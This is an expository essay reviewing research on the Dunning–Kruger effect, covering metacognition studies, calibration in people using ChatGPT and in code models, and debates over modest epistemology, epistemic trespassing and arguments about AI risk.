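In *Wise Up*, McIntosh, Fowler and colleagues (2019) had people point at a dot, or recall its position after a delay, and say after every trial whether they had hit it. An earlier block of trials measured their skill. Less skilled people were worse at telling hits from misses, as the dual-burden account predicts. In a second study, the researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone succeeded equally often. The differences in insight remained, but the Dunning–Kruger pattern disappeared, so poor insight was not enough to produce it.

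In 2022, McIntosh and colleagues moved from pointing at a dot to reasoning, which is closer to the kind of skill Kruger and Dunning had in mind. They tested 151 current and former university students on puzzles that showed a grid of shapes with one missing and two candidates to fill the gap. Participants first did 48 puzzles to measure their skill. They then did 90 more and rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each one.

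McIntosh and colleagues first measured metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. It correlated at .66 with performance, so weak performers did have less insight. But as *How to measure metacognition* explains, sensitivity rises with performance on the task anyway. A person who can barely make out the pattern in a puzzle has little information for judging their answer to it. The researchers therefore also calculated metacognitive efficiency, which compares a person's sensitivity with the level expected from their performance. Efficiency showed no clear relation to performance. Weak performers seemed to have less information about their answers but to use it as well as anyone else.

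Even if everyone judges their answers as well as their information allows, the misjudgment rate will fall as skill rises. The better fit of the skill-dependent version of Jansen's model therefore supports the narrow dual-burden account, in which people who don't know the rules of grammar can't see their mistakes, but it isn't evidence of a separate weakness in metacognition.

McIntosh and colleagues then used path analysis, which splits a correlation into the routes that might produce it. Skill correlated at −.54 with how much people overestimated their rank. The route through test performance contributed −.69, while the routes through metacognition contributed +.15, which runs slightly against the Dunning–Kruger pattern. They say the results "refute the dual-burden account".

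That claim is too strong, because overestimation is the guess minus the performance, so performance was likely to dominate whatever the psychological cause. The choice of test may also explain why metacognition worked against the pattern. With two options per puzzle, hardly anyone gets fewer than half right, and in that range, misjudging right and wrong answers at the same rate lowers a person's count of correct answers. Someone with 60 of 90 right who misjudges 40 percent of their answers will count only 48. Jansen's questions had five options, so low scores were common. Someone with 5 of 20 right on that test who misjudges 45 percent of their answers would count 9.5. Poor insight could therefore reduce overestimation on the two-option test and increase it on Jansen's.

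McIntosh and colleagues allow for special cases in which people confidently follow a wrong rule. The 1999 card task, where students who used a wrong method got nearly every answer wrong, looks like one of these cases.

### Less confident, but unconfident enough?

The weakest performers on the grid puzzles were also less confident than the strongest. In *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*, McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues (2026) gave 537 British adults 30 true-or-false questions about viruses, vaccines and probability. People who knew less were again less confident, even after the researchers adjusted for how many answers they got wrong, and were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

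McIntosh and colleagues describe an earlier survey in which Claessens and colleagues quizzed 2,043 hospital visitors about Covid. The visitors rated their own knowledge at close to 7 out of 10 whatever their score, so the lowest scorers looked very overconfident. But when visitors rated how certain they were of single answers, the lowest scorers were considerably less certain than the highest. An overall rating may be little more than a default that people give when they have no idea of their score.

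These results are evidence against the popular belief that the least competent people are the most confident. They are weaker evidence against Kruger and Dunning, because a person can be less confident than an expert and still be overconfident. On the grid puzzles, the weakest performers scored barely above chance but rated their confidence at about 2.3 out of 4 on average. McIntosh and colleagues consider this appropriate because the best performers gave similar ratings to the puzzles they got wrong. But a rating such as "a little confident" doesn't show how many answers a person expects to have right, so it can't show whether they expect too many.

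### People working with ChatGPT

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) gave Jansen's logic questions to people who had ChatGPT (a May 2024 version of GPT-4o) on the same screen. Participants had to send at least one prompt per question, and at the end they guessed how many they had got right. In Study 1, 246 people scored between 3 and 4 points higher than Jansen's unaided sample and overestimated their scores by a similar amount. Study 2 added an unaided control group and promised a bonus for accurate guesses.

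| Group | People | Average score (of 20) | Average guess | Overestimate | Standard deviation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jansen's sample, no AI | 3,543 | 9.45 | 10.86 | 1.4 | 3.59 |
| Study 1, with AI | 246 | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.5 | 2.88 |
| Study 2, with AI | 245 | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.8 | 2.44 |
| Study 2, no AI | 207 | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.9 | 3.59 |

People in the control group, who did not use AI, were just as far off in judging themselves, which weakens the idea that using AI makes people overestimate themselves more. AI seemed to increase the error in Study 1 only because Jansen's sample, which also worked without AI, had been unusually accurate. It is unclear why the two unaided groups differed so much on the same questions.

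The control group also provides an outside check on Jansen's model. Fernandes and colleagues measured how often a person's confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one, and got an average of .61, where .5 means no insight. A misjudgment rate of 40 percent would give .60, and 45 percent would give .55. The rates in Jansen's model are therefore close to what people's confidence in single answers suggests, even though they look implausibly high.

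Fernandes and colleagues report that the Dunning–Kruger effect "ceased to exist" when people used AI, but a quartile plot of their data still shows it. In Study 1, the 110 lowest scorers averaged 10.8 right answers and guessed they had 15.3, while the 22 highest scorers had 16 and guessed 17.7. The claim is based on a parameter in their statistical model that they call metacognitive noise. At a value of 1, guesses rise in step with skill, and at higher values they rise more slowly. They estimated it at 1.78 for Jansen's sample and 1.01 for AI users in Study 1. In Study 2, their estimates were 1.53 without AI and 1.13 with it.

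This parameter is the same for everyone in a group, so it describes noise plus bias and can't show whether weak performers have less insight. It's also unclear whether guesses kept pace with scores. The correlations and spreads that Fernandes and colleagues report imply that AI users' guesses were only about 0.4 higher for each additional right answer. Their model estimates each person's skill from the score and the guess together, which may make the two seem more closely linked than they are.

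AI also flattened the pattern by narrowing the spread of scores, which fell by about a third in Study 2. If guesses follow scores as loosely as before, the gap between the overestimates of weak and strong performers will also shrink by a third, even if nobody judges their own performance any better. In Study 1, everyone in the upper three quartiles scored 14, 15 or 16. About 59 percent of participants described relying heavily on ChatGPT, often by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. When people copy from the same model, a one-point difference in their scores is weak evidence of a difference in skill.

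These participants were largely estimating ChatGPT's score. It averaged 13.65 on its own, but they thought it would have got about 18. Their overestimate may therefore reflect too much trust in the tool rather than a high opinion of themselves. The overestimate also depends on the model, since a guess of 17 would be too low with an assistant that got 19 right.

### "Reverse Dunning–Kruger" and Koch's alternative

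In both studies, the people who did best on the logic questions overestimated themselves least. A true reversal of the Dunning–Kruger effect would mean that they overestimated themselves most, but some press coverage, such as Hudson's *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, described the effect as reversed. That label comes from a different result, in which people who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores more. The correlation was only about .2, and technical understanding had almost no relation to the scores themselves. Technical understanding was also self-reported, so the correlation may reflect a tendency of some people to rate themselves highly on everything.

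Koch (2026) reviews this research in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* and argues against the common claim that AI amplifies the Dunning–Kruger effect. Koch proposes that AI separates four things that usually go together: the quality of the work, the person's understanding, their view of their own ability, and how well their confidence matches their accuracy. On this account, people see polished work and raise their opinion of themselves, even if they have understood little of it.

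Koch's best support comes from studies of learning and persuasion. Bastani and colleagues gave students a GPT-4 tutor that raised their practice results by 48 percent, but the students then did 17 percent worse than a control group that had not used it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites evidence that students who practiced with unrestricted access to a language model did not recognize that they later did worse on an exam without it. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer AI explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Koch also relies on Fernandes and colleagues for the claim that AI widens the gap between performance and self-assessment, but their control group does not support it.

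### Language models judging their own answers

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) looks for the pattern in language models. The researchers asked six models multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages and had them rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 1. They also showed the models pairs of questions and asked which one they were more confident of answering. Using rating systems such as Elo, which is used in chess, the researchers converted these choices into a score for each question and rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1.

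Weaker models, such as Mistral and Phi-3, showed the largest gap between confidence and accuracy, while GPT-4o's confidence was closer to its accuracy. Models were most overconfident in rare programming languages such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon, and were well calibrated or underconfident in Python and JavaScript.

The study still has the regression problem, because it subtracts accuracy from confidence and then compares the result with accuracy. Suppose a model always states 80 percent confidence. If it gets half the COBOL questions right and 90 percent of the Python ones, it will be 30 points overconfident in COBOL and 10 points underconfident in Python, though it has no insight into its accuracy in either. The pairwise measure has a further problem, because ranking a model's questions against each other can't show how many it will get right. If the rescaled scores average near the middle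 for every model, weak models will look overconfident and strong ones underconfident.

The paper's correlations don't support the claim, because they define overestimation differently, as stated confidence minus pairwise confidence. Overestimation in this sense rises with accuracy. The paper also gives identical correlations and p-values for the 37 languages and the six models. The p-value for the main correlation is about 2 in 100 million, which is consistent with 37 data points but impossible with six.

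The researchers leave open whether their effect is purely statistical. A better test would use one set of questions to rank the languages and another to measure overconfidence. It would then check whether confidence separates right from wrong answers less well in the weaker languages. Misplaced confidence about COBOL is a practical problem for a programmer, whatever causes it.

Koch also cites a study by Qazi and colleagues in which smaller models fact-checked less accurately than larger ones but expressed more confidence. This pattern is closer to the popular caricature of the Dunning–Kruger effect than to the data on people.

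A model's rate of guessing when it doesn't know the answer covers only the questions it fails, so the rate doesn't measure how much the model knows or how well it would predict its own score. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 60 percent of the rest gives 6 wrong answers, the same number as a model that answers 40 correctly and guesses on 10 percent of the rest. Models may also guess because training rewarded it, just as students sensibly fill in every blank on an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. To find a Dunning–Kruger pattern, researchers would need each model's predicted and actual scores, both in subjects it knows well and in subjects it knows badly.

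## The effect as an argument for modesty, and in judging claims about AI

If people are poor judges of their own ability, perhaps they should trust their reasoning less when it disagrees with experts or the majority. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher best known for warning that AI could destroy humanity, calls arguments of this kind "modest epistemology". He argues against them in *Inadequate Equilibria*, a book about when someone can expect to do better than the experts.

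In the chapter *Inadequacy and Modesty*, Yudkowsky (2017) quotes the leader of an organization in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others. The leader pointed to the original Dunning–Kruger study, in which people in the lower half thought they had beaten about 60 percent of test-takers and people in the upper half about 70 percent. If strong and weak performers give such similar answers, believing that you are skilled is weak evidence that you are. The leader thought it wiser to remember the base rate, a 50 percent chance of being below average.

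The software developer Hal Finney went further in *Philosophical Majoritarianism*, proposing that people adopt the majority opinion by default and depart from it only for very strong reasons. He pictured opinions as a bell curve, with the truth off to one side of the peak. Only people who are closer to the truth than the average opinion should keep their own view, and they always make up less than half of the population because they are all on the same side of the peak. If the average opinion is wrong by half a standard deviation, for example, they make up 34 percent. Someone with good evidence of being in that group has no reason to switch, but Finney thought overconfidence makes people too ready to believe they belong to it.

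Yudkowsky also describes a version that applies to reasoning itself. Not everyone can be better than average at working out who is right in a disagreement. A young-earth creationist will also have plausible-sounding reasons for thinking they are better than average at it, so, the argument goes, your own shouldn't reassure you.

### What a self-rating is worth

The leader's figures give the average self-rating at each level of skill, but this argument depends on the likely skill at each self-rating. Someone who doubts their own ability knows how they rate themselves and wants to know how skilled they are likely to be.

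The humor study from 1999 provides enough to estimate it, since the correlation between self-rating and score there was .39. If we measure both quantities in standard deviations from their averages and assume that they follow bell curves,

expected skill = 0.39 × self-rating

Someone who places themselves at the 66th percentile, the average self-rating in that study, should expect to be at the 50th. Someone whose self-rating is one standard deviation higher should expect to be at about the 65th, and has about a two-in-three chance of being above average. About a third of people with that higher self-rating will still fall below the 30th percentile or above the 90th. In the logic study, where the highest correlation was .19, someone whose self-rating is one standard deviation above average should expect to be no higher than the 58th percentile.

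A good test is much better evidence of skill than a self-rating. Suppose a test correlates at .8 with skill, and its errors are unrelated to the errors in people's self-ratings. Someone with the higher self-rating should expect to be at about the 28th percentile of skill if they score one standard deviation below average on the test, and at about the 82nd if they score one standard deviation above. With the low test score, lowering their self-rating to the average would only move the estimate from the 28th percentile to the 23rd.

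The leader was therefore right that self-ratings are weak evidence, and would be right even if the dual-burden account were wrong, because the calculation uses only the correlation. But 50 percent is the right starting point only for someone who knows nothing else about themselves. The starting point also depends on the comparison group, since a below-average student at Cornell might have been above average almost anywhere else.

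The creationist version is harder to support with the data. Weaker performers on the grid puzzles were less confident than stronger ones, so a person's confidence carries some information about their skill.

### Rule M

Yudkowsky's main reply is that people should use everything they know about themselves. Someone who has studied the research on bias and practiced making calibrated predictions should ask how reliable people with that training are. He thinks modest epistemology reduces all this to "I reason in a way that I think is good", which is true of almost everyone.

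The usual response is that a crackpot could say the same. Yudkowsky answers with a programmers' saying that nobody will ever invent a language that makes it hard to write bad code. Crackpots can misuse any advice about reasoning, so he doesn't think we should choose advice based on whether it would stop them.

He then tries to state the rule behind modest epistemology, which he calls Rule M. Take everyone who thinks their way of reasoning is better than average, including people who rely on the Bible, on the words of Muhammad or on Bayes' rule. This group is wrong at some average rate, and most members think they are exceptions. Under Rule M, each of them must assume that they are wrong at the group's average rate, and may not ask how often people who use their particular method are wrong.

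Yudkowsky argues that this rule has absurd consequences. Someone had suggested to him that we treat brains as receivers handed out at random, so that nobody can assume theirs is better than average. Yudkowsky asked why this person didn't then believe in God, since most people do. The person replied, "Just no." Yudkowsky thinks that anyone who gives this answer has accepted that people may sometimes trust their own reasoning over the majority's, and must explain why they may not do so elsewhere.

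His other example is a machine that really is far more intelligent than any human. Many psychiatric patients have believed this about themselves, and all of them have been wrong. Under Rule M, the machine would have to conclude that it is a psychiatric patient. It couldn't appeal to its memories of being built by engineers, because patients also have stories about why they are special. By the same reasoning, you should now believe there is about a one-in-three chance that you are asleep, since people who are dreaming usually think they are awake.

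These examples count against a rule that forbids people from using specific evidence about themselves. They don't show that people usually have such evidence, or that they judge it fairly when they do. Someone who has taken a course on bias may have learned to reason better, or only to spot bias in others. A track record of predictions would help to tell which.

### The stronger case for modesty

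Many defenders of modesty would reject Rule M too. Their best argument doesn't involve the Dunning–Kruger effect. Suppose two people are equally well informed and equally reliable at identifying trees. After sharing all their reasons, one is 80 percent sure that a tree is an oak and the other is 40 percent sure. An outsider who knows nothing about trees but knows all this should settle on about 60 percent. The two people know everything the outsider knows about their reliability, and the fact that an opinion is their own is not evidence for it, so they should do the same. Philosophers call this the equal weight view.

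The average of the two opinions already includes your own view of the evidence, so using it doesn't ignore that view. If you then lean back toward your own opinion because the leaf shape still looks convincing, you count it twice. The advantage of averaging grows with more people. If 100 people make independent errors of similar size and have no shared bias, their average will typically be off by a tenth as much as a single person is.

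On this view, the opinions of people who know more should get more weight, so modesty usually means following the experts. A critic who disagrees with the experts has to show that he or she is more reliable than them overall, not just that they are biased. Economists may have political biases, for example, but so do amateurs who read about economics, and the economists also know more. Listing famous outsiders who turned out to be right isn't enough either, because it leaves out the outsiders who turned out to be wrong.

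This answers the example about God fairly well. Religious believers mostly did not reach their beliefs independently, and a modest person can give more weight to people who have studied the question. But deciding whose opinions to count, and how much, requires judgment. Robin Hanson pointed out in *Challenges of Majoritarianism* that even averaging is not straightforward, because there is more than one way to average probabilities. If one person gives an event a 1 percent chance and another gives it 49 percent, the ordinary average is 25 percent and the geometric average is 7 percent.

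Modesty also seems to undermine itself, since most people don't accept it. Finney replied that most people do follow the crowd in practice. He also exempted the belief in modesty itself, arguing that an overconfident person would be unlikely to choose it. This defense is weak because people can be overconfident about a theory of humility as easily as about anything else.

A better-known worry is that if everyone deferred to experts, nobody would discover that the experts were wrong. Defenders of modesty distinguish the opinion a person reaches alone from the one they act on. A researcher can spend years on an unpopular theory and argue for it in public while accepting that it is probably false.

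The two sides agree on more than they seem to. Yudkowsky himself became reluctant to disagree with one colleague, Anna Salamon, after they spent months on a teaching plan she had advised against, which then failed. He had heard her reasons and still misjudged which of them was more likely to be right. Both sides would let a track record like this change whom they trust, but they disagree about what to do when there isn't one.

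### Incentives and the Bank of Japan

In that situation, Yudkowsky would look at incentives. He doesn't think he can outguess the stock market over the next few months, because anyone who spots a mispriced share can make money by trading on it, and the trading corrects the price. But only the Bank of Japan can set Japan's monetary policy, and its governors earn no bonus when the economy grows. If they make a mistake, nobody else can profit by fixing it, so an outsider shouldn't be too surprised to find one.

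Yudkowsky had concluded from economics blogs that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money, at a cost of trillions of dollars. A friend he calls John asked how he could know this, since he was not an economist. Less than a month later, the Bank began creating money on a huge scale under a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda. According to Yudkowsky, inflation-adjusted economic output had been declining, and then grew by 2.3 percent.

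The data don't support that account. Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, checked the official figures and found that output had not been falling before 2013, except during the Great Recession. Output grew by about 2 percent in 2013, but Barnett saw no clear change in the trend afterward. *Bank of Japan's Monetary Policy to Work on Expectations* (2023) recounts that the Bank also tried and failed from 2013 to 2022 to reach 2 percent inflation by changing people's expectations.

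The new policy may still have helped. Japan's working-age population was shrinking, so steady growth could hide some benefit, and Barnett doesn't think the Bank was wrong to create more money. One could also argue that the Bank never did enough to test the theory, but that would mean Yudkowsky had presented an untested theory as confirmed.

The mistake doesn't refute the argument about incentives, which is only that institutions like the Bank can go badly wrong. It does weaken the further claim that a careful reader of blogs can tell when they have. Yudkowsky notes that Nobel laureates had also criticized the Bank, so the example was never a clear case of an outsider against the experts. He was choosing between groups of experts, which still takes some skill.

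His other main example is cheaper to test. His wife had severe winter depression that an ordinary light box did not relieve, so he put up 130 LED bulbs for about $600, and she improved. One person's improvement can't show that the treatment works in general. But when a test costs $600 and carries little risk, a person can run it without first judging their own ability.

### Experts outside their own field

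Experts have good evidence of their skill in their own field, which may tempt them to trust their judgment in other fields. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Ballantyne (2018) calls it trespassing when experts pass judgment in a field where they lack competence. His main example is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and later promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer.

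Less obvious cases arise with what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from several fields. Whether people have free will, for example, is now a question for neuroscientists and psychologists as well as philosophers. He considers three excuses an expert might give for answering such a question alone:

- The other field has nothing relevant to offer. This is true of astrology, but outsiders often dismiss fields they don't understand.
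- The expert's own evidence already settles the question. If so, it is odd that specialists are still arguing about it.
- The expert's skills carry over to the other field.

Ballantyne tests the last excuse against research on how well skills transfer. In one study, historians and high school students interpreted documents about a battle in the American Revolution. Specialists in American history did best, but historians of other periods did better than the students, which suggests that skills transfer partially. In another study, researchers told middle school students that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. About three quarters gave a number, because they treated it like an ordinary math problem. Ballantyne concludes that experts need a track record in the new field before they can assume their skills work there.

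He brings in the Dunning–Kruger effect only at the end, to explain why trespassers stay confident. His argument doesn't depend on it, since the advice follows from the missing evidence and the research on transfer. A distinguished chemist in a new field may also be more like Sanchez and Dunning's overconfident beginners than like the bottom quartile at Cornell.

Ballantyne and Dunning later described a survey in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf*. People who knew less about how the scientific method limits what scientists can claim tended to distrust scientists more on topics such as vaccines and climate change. This links ignorance to distrust of experts, but not to overestimating one's own knowledge.

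Noah Smith objected in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* that someone has to decide where the boundaries of expertise lie, which is a serious difficulty when experts in several fields claim the same question. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that outsiders have the relevant skills more often than most philosophers have recognized, but must also know how and to whom to defer. Ballantyne objects to outsiders holding confident opinions on a question, but not to their investigating it, and he suggests that they work with people from the other field.

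### Arguments about AI

Yudkowsky applies his approach to AI alignment, the problem of giving AI systems goals that remain safe as the systems become more capable. Before 2015, hardly any academics worked on it. He asks whether he should have taken this to mean that there was no useful work to do.

How strongly academics' neglect of a subject counts against it depends on how likely they were to take up useful work. Suppose we start with even odds that useful work existed. If academics would have taken it up 90 percent of the time, their absence lowers the chance to 9 percent. If they would have done so only 20 percent of the time, because the subject offered few grants or jobs, the chance falls only to 44 percent. Neglect is therefore weak evidence when nobody had much reason to look. But it doesn't show that any particular project was useful either. The later growth of the field shows mainly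 that more people became interested.

Each side in the dispute over AI risk can accuse the other of overestimating how much it knows. Intelligibberish's *The Dunning-Kruger Apocalypse*, written in the voice of an AI, uses the effect against experts who dismiss the danger. It cites Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, in which those who knew least about safety concepts were the least worried and the most confident that they could turn a dangerous system off. The survey found a link between knowledge and worry, which is not the Dunning–Kruger pattern. Worry could also lead to knowledge, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about safety.

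The engineer Cantrill (2026), in *Fool's Expertise*, makes a similar complaint about Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who warns about its dangers. Cantrill argues that Hinton's claims go far beyond his expertise, and cites Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists. Cantrill says Hinton had not understood that radiologists do much more than interpret images. He is accusing Hinton of trespassing, and the failed prediction is evidence about Hinton's judgment of how AI affects jobs. But whether AI endangers humanity is a hybridized question that involves computer science, economics, security and politics, so an engineer who is confident that there is no danger is trespassing too.

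The same is true of a public quarrel between the psychologist Steven Pinker, who doubts that AI is so dangerous, and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who answered him in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). Neither is an AI researcher, so each could dismiss the other as an outsider, but doing so would teach them nothing about AI.

Accusing someone of the Dunning–Kruger effect gives us little information about their competence. The dual-burden account predicts that an incompetent person won't see their incompetence and will deny the charge, but a competent person will also deny it, correctly, so a denial is almost no evidence either way. The accused can also make the same accusation in return. To support the charge, the accuser has to show that the other person is wrong about the subject, and doing that wins the argument without any appeal to the effect.

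Track records help, but only on questions that someone has tested. The philosopher Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, is skeptical that superintelligence will soon transform the world, but refuses to dismiss those who expect it, partly because some of them have impressive forecasting records. Yudkowsky lost bets to John, who expected AI to improve faster on certain measures than Yudkowsky did. Those losses are a good reason to trust John over Yudkowsky on the pace of AI progress. They are much weaker evidence about whether Yudkowsky is right that AI is dangerous, and if anything they suggest there is less time to find out.
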